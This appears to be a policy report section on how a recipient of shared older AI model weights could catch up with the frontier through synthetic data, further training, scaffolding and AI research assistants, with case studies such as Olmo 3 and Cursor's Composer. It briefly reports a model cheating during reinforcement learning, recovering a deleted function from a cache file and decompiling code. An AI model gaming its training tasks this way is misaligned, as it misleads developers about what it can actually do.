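A sharer could try to build the defence into the weights before handing them over. Some researchers have fine-tuned teachers to be hard to imitate, in one case by changing only the model's last layer, but they haven't tested the result against an adaptive student. A recipient might also undo the change by training the model further. A defence that survived could make the model less useful for the purposes the sharer meant to allow.

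A sharer that transfers the weights can still keep back other things, such as the version of the model from before reinforcement learning and the questions it used in post-training. Yang and colleagues found that students learned more from exaggerated targets when the researchers could compare the teacher with that earlier version. Li and colleagues got better results when they drew the student's questions from the teacher's training data. Withholding both would make distillation less efficient, but the recipient could still use the basic methods with the final weights alone.

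## Synthetic data: using the older model to make and check training material

A recipient can also use the shared model to prepare training material for a new one. The older model rewrites web pages, invents mathematics problems or marks answers, and the recipient adds the results to its other training data. The new model may be larger than the old one and learn from many other sources, so the old model's ability doesn't limit it in the same way as in distillation, where the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers.

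In practice the two routes overlap. Lambert writes in Interconnects that "synthetic data" is a better name for most of what people now call distillation, and that much of it involves using many tokens to refine data a developer already has. The effect on the lag depends mainly on whether the process adds information that the older model lacked. A textbook the model writes from memory can only pass on what the model has learned, including its mistakes. But if a person wrote the original text, or a program runs each answer and rejects the ones that fail, the material can be better than what the older model reliably produces alone.

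### Rewriting and filtering web text

Much of the web makes poor training text. A developer can keep only the pages that a model scores highly, or have the model rewrite pages in a more useful form. Scoring selects among existing pages, and the facts in a rewritten page still come from its human author.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods by training a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch on each kind of text and averaging its scores on twelve benchmarks. A small model, Gemma 3 1B, rewrote pages that a classifier based on Llama 3 70B's judgements had rated from 0 to 5 for educational value.

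| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-rated pages | 8.8 |
| High-rated pages | 11.8 |
| Half high-rated pages, half low-rated pages rewritten as tutorials | 13.0 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web dataset tested | 13.8 |
| Half high-rated pages, half high-rated pages rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Half high-rated pages, half high-rated pages rewritten as mathematics problems | 15.3 |

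Rewriting made even the low-rated pages worth using. But pages paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia scored only 13.1, below DCLM, so the benefit came mainly from turning text into problems, tables or questions. Some of that benefit may arise because the tests also consist of questions. The table format raised one reading-comprehension score by nearly 19 points, while scores for everyday common sense fell.

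Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With enough data, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. A recipient that already filters its data would probably reduce its compute needs by much less, because the web text in the comparison was an unfiltered crawl. Kang and colleagues also found that synthetic data seemed less favourable as models grew larger.

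### Writing problems and checking solutions

A model can also write new problems based on existing ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI made some of the training data for its open model of the same name. A model wrote 100 variations on each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark, then wrote solutions in Python and discussions of them in English. A short training run on this material, mixed equally with web text, raised the score on MATH by 13.2 points. People had written the original problems, so the model didn't have to come up with good mathematics problems from scratch.

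The solutions are harder to get right. Suppose the older model solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten. If it makes twenty independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time. With a reliable checker, the recipient can keep only the correct attempts, an average of two per problem. It then has solutions to most of the problems, even though the older model usually gets them wrong. A new model trained on these solutions might solve such problems far more than one time in ten.

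The 88% depends on the model having the same chance of solving each problem. If it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the others, further attempts won't solve any more of them.

An unreliable checker changes the result a great deal. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, and suppose the checker accepts all of these and a share f of the wrong ones. The share of wrong solutions in the data is then

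(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Attempts that are correct | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | Accepts 5% | Accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of the data is wrong | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 8% | 31% | 47% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 91% |

A checker that is good enough for easy problems can ruin the data on hard ones, which are the ones a recipient most needs to get beyond the shared model. Making more attempts doesn't help, because it adds right and wrong solutions in the same proportion. Checking twice helps only if the two checks make different mistakes, and a model that grades its own work is likely to miss the same error again. Even a perfect check of the final answer can let through a solution based on faulty reasoning.

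Ettinger and colleagues avoided most of this by using problems that a Python program could check. They wrote code to generate the problems, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write solutions, and discarded the wrong ones. When this material made up about 5% of a short training run, scores on mathematics and programming tests rose by one or two points.

### Building tasks and grading open-ended answers

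In reinforcement learning, the new model makes its own attempts, so the older model can supply a task without supplying the answer. Suppose the recipient has a working program with a set of tests. The older model inserts a fault, ordinary software confirms that the tests now fail, and the new model has to repair the program. The older model might be unable to find a fault like this in someone else's code, but here it only has to create one. The new information comes from the people who wrote the program and its tests, and from running the program and tests.

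If the older model also writes the tests, its mistakes do more harm than in the example with twenty attempts. A filter that wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers lets through a small but steady number of them. But reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, so it can turn a rare way of passing a bad test into the new model's usual behavior.

Developers can't use a program to decide whether a legal memo or a research plan is good, so they write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a model score each answer against it. A human expert can add new information through the criteria. If a doctor lists the warning signs that an answer must mention, an older model can check for them even if it would not have thought of them itself. If the older model also writes the rubric, the recipient relies entirely on judging being easier than writing. Judging is often easier, but as the new model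 becomes more capable than the older one, the older model's scores will stop separating good answers from better ones.

There is little public evidence on how much rubric grading helps a follower. Lambert thinks DeepSeek was only experimenting when it had Claude grade answers, because its access was spread across too many accounts to work well for a live training run. A recipient with the weights could avoid this problem by running the grader alongside the model it was training.

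### Olmo 3 and Inkling

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case of a developer using other companies' models in this way. Its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B with one-sixth as many training tokens. That saving is an upper limit on what synthetic data contributed, because Ettinger and colleagues also removed duplicates more thoroughly, repeated the best web pages, tuned the mixture of topics and added a large collection of scientific papers.

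The first training stage used 5.5 trillion tokens of natural text. Synthetic data appeared mainly in post-training and in a second stage of 100 billion tokens, where it made up about 58% of the text, or only about 1% of the text in the first two stages combined. The synthetic data did help. In a test that held the total number of tokens constant, adding written-out reasoning and examples of following instructions raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. These gains can't be converted into a number of tokens saved.

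Olmo also did not match Qwen 3 on every test. A later version, Olmo 3.1, scored higher than Qwen on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% against 70.9%) but lower on GPQA's graduate-level science questions (57.5% against 67.3%).

Synthetic data that saves training tokens can still take a lot of compute to make. According to Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, the team used millions of GPU hours to make synthetic data, much of it on a government supercomputer. Training the model took 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or about 1.4 million GPU hours. The chips differ, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but making the data clearly took a large share of the total compute.

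Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its first foundation model, Inkling, from scratch but used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* adds that the Kimi data was used to start Inkling's fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* confirms that the company generates and uses synthetic data.

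Thinking Machines, a well-funded laboratory, considered another developer's open model worth using for Inkling, even though it could train its own base model. It acknowledges that Inkling isn't the strongest model available. We can't tell whether the Kimi data brought the company nearer the frontier, because there is no version of Inkling trained without that data for comparison.

Drawing on this case, the technology investor Sequoia proposes that American laboratories sell verified Western and allied companies the right to train on their models' outputs. The laboratories could keep this access behind the frontier, limit it to certain capabilities, and meter and audit it. Sequoia does not say how long the delay would be, but it evidently expects outputs from older models to be worth paying for.

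### Model collapse

A common objection to synthetic data is that models trained on it get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found severe degradation. Rare material disappears first. Suppose each model learns from 1,000 documents written by its predecessor, and a fact appears in one document in 1,000. The chance that none of the documents contains the fact is 37%, and if none does, no later model in the series can recover it.

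The same year, Dohmatob and colleagues found that as little as 1% synthetic data could cause collapse in a small model trained on children's stories, and argued that larger models might reduce the effect without preventing it, according to Kang and colleagues.

Hugging Face replies in *The Synthetic Data Playbook* that nobody trains models in such a closed loop. Developers mix synthetic text with human text and base much of the synthetic text on real documents. A checker also adds information from outside the loop, but it can't restore topics that the generating model never writes about.

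The experiments mostly support this reply. Kang and colleagues found no degradation from rewritten web text, but they did find the pattern that the collapse papers predict with textbooks a model had written from keywords. Niklaus and colleagues got an average score of 12.3 from rewritten tutorials alone and 14.3 from an equal mixture with web text. Kang and colleagues put the best proportion of synthetic text at about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found a peak between 60% and 80%, so the best proportion probably depends on the material.

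Both teams tested a single round of training, so they can't rule out a slow decline over many rounds. A recipient that repeatedly trained new models on its own models' output would be closer to Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. A recipient that received a new shared model every few months would at least use material from outside its own series of models.

### How much a newer model would add

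Using a better model to rewrite web text helps surprisingly little. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote text with models of different sizes and trained a 6.2-billion-parameter student on each one's output. The student scored 14.4 with a rewriter of 270 million parameters, 16.9 with 1 billion, 17.1 with 12 billion and 16.7 with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B produced better data than the 3B version, but that the 70B version's data was no better than the 8B's and sometimes worse. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, likewise reports that gains are small beyond 3 billion parameters and that a model's quality doesn't predict how well it rewrites.

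A more capable model can produce worse training data, partly because its outputs can be too similar. Niklaus and colleagues had several small models turn web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 followed the instructions perfectly in a sample of 1,000, but in a larger sample more than three-quarters of its outputs began with the same word. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better.

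These experiments mostly compare small models with large ones, but there is some evidence about age too. Kang and colleagues got their main results with a 2023 Mistral model that was about two years old when their paper appeared. Ettinger and colleagues used the newer Qwen 3 to remake two mathematics datasets because the originals, which Llama models had rewritten, carried licence restrictions. The new versions improved scores on MATH by 1.0 and 2.5 points more than the originals had. On GSM8K, one did 2.9 points better and the other 0.3 points worse. The new versions also differed from the originals in the amount of text, so even these small gains may not come from the newer model.

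A year's delay therefore gives the sharer almost no protection against rewriting and filtering. But the recipient also gains almost nothing from using the shared model for these tasks, because small models that anyone can download do them as well and use far less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU hours. An earlier project needed about 352,000 GPU hours to produce 400 billion tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, and a frontier model would probably need many more. A recipient might progress quickly by rewriting the web, but little of that progress would count as erosion.

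For problems that the older model can already sometimes solve, a newer model mainly saves compute. If the older model solves a problem one time in ten and the newer one solves it one time in five, the older model needs twenty attempts for a nearly 90% chance of a correct solution, and the newer one needs ten. On harder problems, the gap matters more. If the older model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, twenty attempts give it only a 2% chance, and it would need about 2,100 to reach 88%. At that success rate, even a checker that accepted only 1% of wrong answers would leave about ten wrong solutions for every right one. The lag protects the sharer's lead best on such problems, especially where checking takes a lot of work or depends on judgement.

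The choice of models for Olmo 3 fits this pattern. Ettinger and colleagues used two 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 32B, to turn online discussions and encyclopedia articles into questions. They used the newer GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write out reasoning. Each set of questions improved the scores it targeted by about two points, so models a year or more old were still useful for simpler work.

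As with distillation, a recipient with strong laboratories would gain mainly in areas where its own model almost never succeeds and the older one sometimes does.

Finally, synthetic data could help sooner in post-training. Training Olmo 3's base model took about 47 days, and post-training took nine. To use new web text, the recipient would have to repeat most of the base-model training while frontier models kept improving. New post-training tasks and solutions could take effect within weeks, although the recipient would first have to generate and check them.

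## Further training and scaffolding of the received model

A recipient with the weights can improve the shared model instead of building a new one. It can train the model further, or leave the weights unchanged and build better software around them. Both approaches start from the shared model's full ability, so any overall improvement takes the recipient past that level.

| Method | Compute it takes | What the recipient needs from the sharer |
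|---|---|---|
| More training on text | Depends on the amount of text; can be large | Weights, preferably of the base model |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Usually little | Weights, or an owner willing to run the training |
| Reinforcement learning | Many attempts at every task; can exceed the original training | Weights; training code helps with very large models |
| Longer reasoning | More for every answer | API access without tight limits on length |
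| Many attempts, then selection | Twenty attempts cost twenty times as much | API access |
| Tools and memory | Little, apart from longer inputs | API access and documentation of how the model calls tools |
| Teams of copies | Often tens of times as much per answer | API access |

Training code matters more as models grow. Applied Compute, an American company that trains models for customers, had to redesign parts of its software to fine-tune Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has almost three trillion parameters. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes extraordinary strain on the company's training, communication and storage systems. A recipient without engineers who can make such changes could hold the weights for months before improving them.

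### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard early estimate of what these methods add. It measures a method's compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the method. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the method, and an ordinary model needs compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

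Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken over 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
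|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Fine-tuning it to use a web browser | Over 13 on answering questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| An agent program that searches and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
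| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods had a gain above 5 and many were above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues took the numbers from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. They warned that a gain of 5 on one test is worth less than five times the training compute, because the extra compute would improve the model at almost everything.

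These numbers measure what the methods added to models that mostly lacked them. Developers have since made most of these methods a routine part of building a model. The recipient of a 2025 reasoning model can't get a ninefold gain by asking it to think step by step, because the model already does.

### How far reinforcement learning takes a fixed model

Reinforcement learning can change a model a lot without a new base model. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, it raised the small Qwen3 model's score on competition mathematics from 15% to 46%. How much more it can improve a model depends partly on whether it adds new abilities or only makes the model more reliable at what it can already do. Suppose a model solves half of a set of problems on an average attempt, and 80% of them at least once in sixteen attempts. If training only makes it produce its best solutions more often, its score should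 level off near 80%.

Several recent papers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives evidence against this. Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, trained its model Composer 2 on programming tasks and tracked both the average score and the best score over several attempts. Both rose throughout training.

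Even without a ceiling, each gain takes more compute than the last. Microsoft AI (2026) describes long, log-linear improvement from its reinforcement learning, which means that each doubling of compute adds about the same amount of improvement. If a recipient with a fixed number of chips gained four points between the first and second months of training, it would gain the next four by the fourth month and another four by the eighth. A frontier that rises steadily would soon outpace it.

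Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has also trained one base model at very different scales. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company kept the pre-trained model behind SWE-1.5, refined the training recipe and built infrastructure for about a hundred times as much compute. The new model scored 11% higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. That is a modest gain for so much compute, although the model was only partway through its training run. In a July post that Devin Desktop (2026) shared, Cognition wrote that reinforcement learning was "not hitting its limit" and that the company kept seeing gains as it scaled up.

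The recipient also needs training tasks that are hard enough. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that its model began to solve most of its training problems, so the company selected and created harder ones during the run and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one kind of task, an agent removed a feature from a working program and the model had to rebuild it. The model sometimes cheated. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party interface. If a recipient didn't catch this, further training would reinforce the cheating.

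Gains are also largest on tasks like those in training. Cognition and Applied Compute used reinforcement learning to train SWE-check, a model that finds bugs. In *Introducing SWE-Check*, Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 4.6 using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed bugs and false alarms. SWE-check closed a gap of 0.09 on tests similar to its training, but only narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29 on unfamiliar tests.

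### What scaffolding adds

The software around a model can change its score as much as a new version of the model does. In Cursor's tests on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8%, while OpenAI reported 77.3%. For GPT-5.2, the two companies' scores differed by less than two points. Z.ai's GLM-5 did better with Cursor's software, scoring 59.6% against Z.ai's reported 56.2%. Some of these differences have other causes, such as safety filters that made GPT-5.3 Codex refuse three tasks, but a recipient that ran a shared model with unsuitable software could easily lose several points.

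Gai and colleagues, whose experiments on distilling a scaffold appear earlier, also used a proof to explain why a simple program can add so much to a model. For example, a model might only be able to answer whether a one-way street leads directly from one place to another. A program can use those answers to find out whether any route leads from a start to a destination. It keeps a list of the places it has reached and asks the model about the streets leading out of each. On a map with N places, this takes at most N² questions.

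A single model given the whole map has to combine those small answers itself. Gai and colleagues proved that a model with a fixed number of layers can't do this for every map if its written reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes that the complexity class NL is not contained in the class TC⁰, which most theorists believe. The limit is on what the model can represent, so more training examples wouldn't remove it.

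The limit on written reasoning matters because modern reasoning models can write far more. In an experiment with arithmetic expressions that took 20 steps to simplify, a small model that had learned to write out only a few steps did much worse on its own than inside a search program. Once it had learned to write out 19 or 20 steps, it did equally well without the program. A recent shared model may therefore already do some of what a scaffold would add.

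Gai and colleagues' tests on harder mathematics fit this. Their scaffold raised a small Qwen3 model's score on competition problems by about 13 points. They then tried the same kind of scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained intensively to prove theorems. Using up to seven model calls produced no clear gain. A gain appeared only when the model made 27 first attempts and combined them three at a time until one answer remained.

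Scaffolding and training also reinforce each other. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) describes a coding model that learned to repair programs in fixed steps, such as finding the faulty file and then editing it. With reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time, it solved 60.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a record for systems with fixed steps. Its developers argue that this training also prepares a model to work more freely as an agent. Composer 2 likewise learned to summarise its work when a task became too long for its memory, because its training rewarded summaries that led to good solutions.

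A recipient can add a scaffold to its models within days, a tiny fraction of the time that further training takes. But the sharer can use the same scaffold with its newer model, so a comparison that gives only the recipient's model a good scaffold would overstate how much the recipient had caught up.

### American products built on Chinese weights

The closest thing to an experiment on a received model comes from American companies that build on Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* cites a report that Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models by February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. Most of these companies publish little about what they added, but Cursor tested its starting model alongside its own.

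That model was Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI published on January 27, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. By March 20, Cursor had launched Composer 2, and Moonshot congratulated the company in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. Cursor first trained K2.5 on a large amount of text, mostly code, then fine-tuned it and applied reinforcement learning in copies of its own product. In a trial with a smaller Qwen model, Cursor had found that the better a model predicted code after the first stage of training, the more it gained from reinforcement learning.

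Composer 2.5 followed on May 18, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. The table gives Cursor's scores on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repairs to real programs in several programming languages.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 27 | 47.3% | 65.1% |
| Composer 2 | By March 20 | 61.7% | 73.7% |
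| Composer 2.5 | May 18 | 69.3% | 79.8% |

Moonshot itself reported higher scores for K2.5 (50.8% and 73.0%), so part of the apparent gain may come from running K2.5 in software that didn't suit it. But the improvement is real, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents.

Cursor's further training of Moonshot's model also took a lot of compute, accounting for 85% of the total behind Composer 2.5, according to Handy AI. If the other 15% was Moonshot's, Cursor used more than five times as much compute to improve the model as Moonshot had used to make it. This is far more than the 1% that was typical in 2023, and a recipient short of chips could not do the same.

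Cognition worked even faster. Moonshot released the weights of K2.7-Code on June 12 (Digital Applied, 2026), and Cognition launched SWE-1.7, which it built on K2.7, less than four weeks later. Some of the training aimed to change the model's behavior rather than raise its ability. Cognition found that K2.7 completed 87% of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, and it trained SWE-1.7 specifically to be more trustworthy.

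The evidence outside programming is thinner. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026) reports that Harvey, an American company that makes AI for lawyers, built its model Tenet on Kimi K3 and described Tenet's performance on complex legal tasks as state of the art. The article, in China's state-run Global Times, gives no scores.

### Composer's gain in months

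Composer 2 scored 14.4 points higher than K2.5 on Terminal-Bench. In Cursor's comparison, frontier models improved by the same amount between Claude Opus 4.5 (52.1%), which Anthropic released in late November 2025, and GPT-5.4 (66.5%), which OpenAI released in early March 2026. Cursor's work was therefore equivalent to about 3.3 months of frontier progress. Cursor launched Composer 2 within 1.7 months of K2.5's release, so by the earlier rule the erosion would be about 1.6 months.

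That estimate is probably too high. Using the developers' own scores for K2.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 reduces the gain to about 2.4 months and the erosion to 0.7 months. Cursor had also trained two earlier Composer models, so its tasks and software were ready when K2.5 appeared. A recipient doing this for the first time would need longer and might see no erosion.

The measured gain depends even more on the choice of test. On CursorBench, which Cursor made from its engineers' coding sessions, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%. At the pace of the frontier models in the comparison, that is over five months of progress. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored only 0.7 points above the score Moonshot had published for K2.5. Cursor trained its model for the kind of work in its own test and got by far the largest gain there.

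The second round of training, unlike the first, did not narrow the gap on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2.5 gained another 7.6 points in about two months, but so did OpenAI's best model, going from 75.1% for GPT-5.4 to 82.7% for GPT-5.5, so Cursor's model remained 13.4 points behind. Composer 2.5 did overtake GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, with 79.8% against 77.8% in Cursor's comparison, so the frontier evidently moves at different speeds in different kinds of programming.

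### What the original developer can do with the same methods

The main objection to catching up this way is that the sharer has already had a year to improve the model with every method it knew, so few easy gains are left for the recipient. If the recipient then finds a new method that works, the sharer can apply it to a better model.

The Chinese weights support the objection. While Cursor was building Composer 2 from K2.5, Moonshot kept improving its own model. Miraflow reports that, by Moonshot's account, K2.6, which has the same architecture as K2.5, scored 76.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, three points above Composer 2. Moonshot, which also supplied Cognition's base model, overtook Cognition's SWE-1.7 within the month. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* reports that the unmodified K3 scored 58.2% on the company's test of real engineering work, compared with 54.6% for SWE-1.7.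 K3 is nearly three times the size of K2.5, and further training can't give an old model the improvement that comes from greater size.

Cursor evidently reached a similar conclusion. Its next model will be much larger, and the company is training it from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. Cursor says the new model will use its data and training techniques, so its work on K2.5 may still have helped. A recipient could likewise gain experience from a shared model and later apply it to a model of its own. The shared model's scores would not reflect this benefit.

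But the objection is much weaker for a technique that nobody had when the sharer trained the older model. Suppose a sharer had transferred a May 2024 model in May 2025. By then, reasoning models had appeared and DeepSeek had described how it trained R1. The recipient could have applied reinforcement learning for reasoning to a model that had never had it, and might have gained much more than from further tuning with the old methods. A model from mid-2025 would not have offered the same opportunity, because frontier developers were already training their models to reason.

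Applying new post-training methods to the received model recovers only part of the lag. Suppose the frontier is twelve months ahead, with seven months due to larger and better base models and five due to new post-training methods. If the recipient knows enough of the new methods to recover three months but takes two months to apply them, it reduces its lag by one month. If the sharer's developers keep the methods secret, the recipient first has to work them out.

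The Composer results probably overstate what a recipient could do with an ordinary twelve-month-old frontier model. K2.5 was new when Cursor received it, and its developer had far less compute than the American leaders, so the developer had probably left more improvements undone. Cursor also concentrated on programming, where software can check the results. A recipient that wanted a better general model would have to make similar gains in many fields, including some where checking an answer takes an expert.

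A sharer could allow for this by reviewing each model just before transferring it. If a major new training method has become public since the model first appeared, the sharer could apply that method to a copy, measure the improvement and, if the agreement permits, lengthen the delay for that model.

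## The older model as a research assistant

A recipient can also use the shared model to assist its researchers. Unlike distillation, synthetic data and further training, this could have a lasting effect on the recipient's rate of progress as well as its level of capability.

An AI research assistant writes and debugs code, sets up and monitors experiments, analyses the results and suggests what to try next. Today's models are much better at coding than at choosing which ideas are worth testing, and this limits how much they can speed up research as a whole.

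### From faster tasks to faster progress

Suppose an assistant makes 60% of a research team's work five times faster, and the other 40% takes as long as before. Work that took 100 days now takes 40 + 60/5 = 52 days, so the team is about 1.9 times as fast. Even if the assistant did its 60% instantly, the work would take 40 days, and the team would be only 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic says it has seen a clear example of this, as human review became the bottleneck when Claude wrote more of the code.

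Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and an assistant doesn't supply any. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a rough formula, which Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses to estimate the effect:

research speed = (speed of the researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45.

If the team in the example has the same chips as before, its research goes 1.92^0.55, or about 1.4, times as fast. To double its research speed without more chips, the team would have to work 3.5 times as fast.

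Better methods also account for only part of the improvement in new models, because developers keep increasing the compute they use for training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that methods would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, which is equivalent to assuming that methods account for between half and two-thirds of progress. The table completes the example using two-thirds.

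| What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|
| Coding and analysis (60% of the work) | 5 times |
| All of the researchers' work | 1.9 times |
| Improvement of methods, with the same compute | 1.4 times |
| Overall progress in capability | 1.3 times |

A recipient with few chips could gain less than this. Suppose its researchers spend 60% of a project waiting for experiments to finish, and the assistant makes the rest of the project go 1.9 times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1.2 times as fast. If waiting took 30% of the time, it would go 1.5 times as fast.

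Running the assistant also takes compute. By Greenblatt's formula, a recipient that moved a fifth of its research compute to the assistant would lose about 10% of its research speed. Using the assistant through an API would avoid this slowdown, but the sharer could then see what the recipient's researchers were working on.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from a single company. Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR had a small team at Anthropic, whose combined hours equalled those of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team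 did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its main measurement on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

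When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The Anthropic-only estimate may have been higher because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. A recipient has to keep up with the frontier as a whole, so the lower figure may be more relevant.

METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone would make Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI assistance, as it did with the reasoning models that Epoch AI studied, but METR's baseline period already includes most of that acceleration.

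Outsiders can't check the main conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic is right, some of what makes its researchers fast is knowledge that someone who received only the model wouldn't get.

Anthropic's own estimates have been slightly lower. In its August risk report, the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double the speed, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from that version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

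The acceleration is also harder to see in the models that outsiders can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old pace. He thinks the scores of internal models rule this out. Under a fixed lag, a single jump by the leader would set the recipient back once, while a lasting acceleration would set it back further every month.

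### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that doubling the pace would at first require speeding researchers up four- to ninefold. The required speed-up then rises, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates that researchers are now perhaps ten times as fast, though she is very uncertain, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

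Kwa estimates a much lower speed-up from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. Under a standard economic model, the researcher's speed-up is then 8^0.5, or 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other than the model assumes. But AI can produce long-winded code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, so Kwa settles on about 2.5.

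Part of the difference is timing, since Kwa wrote in July and Cotra in November. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on METR's. If the true acceleration were 1.4 instead of 2, the same reasoning would at first require the researchers to be only about three times as fast, which is close to Kwa's result.

Staff surveys can't settle the matter. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably getting more of a speed-up, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably measure how long developers spent on tasks when they ran several agents at once. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report,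 METR (2026) also found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI this spring. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, if the gain were real, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who worked without AI but did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely at the time.

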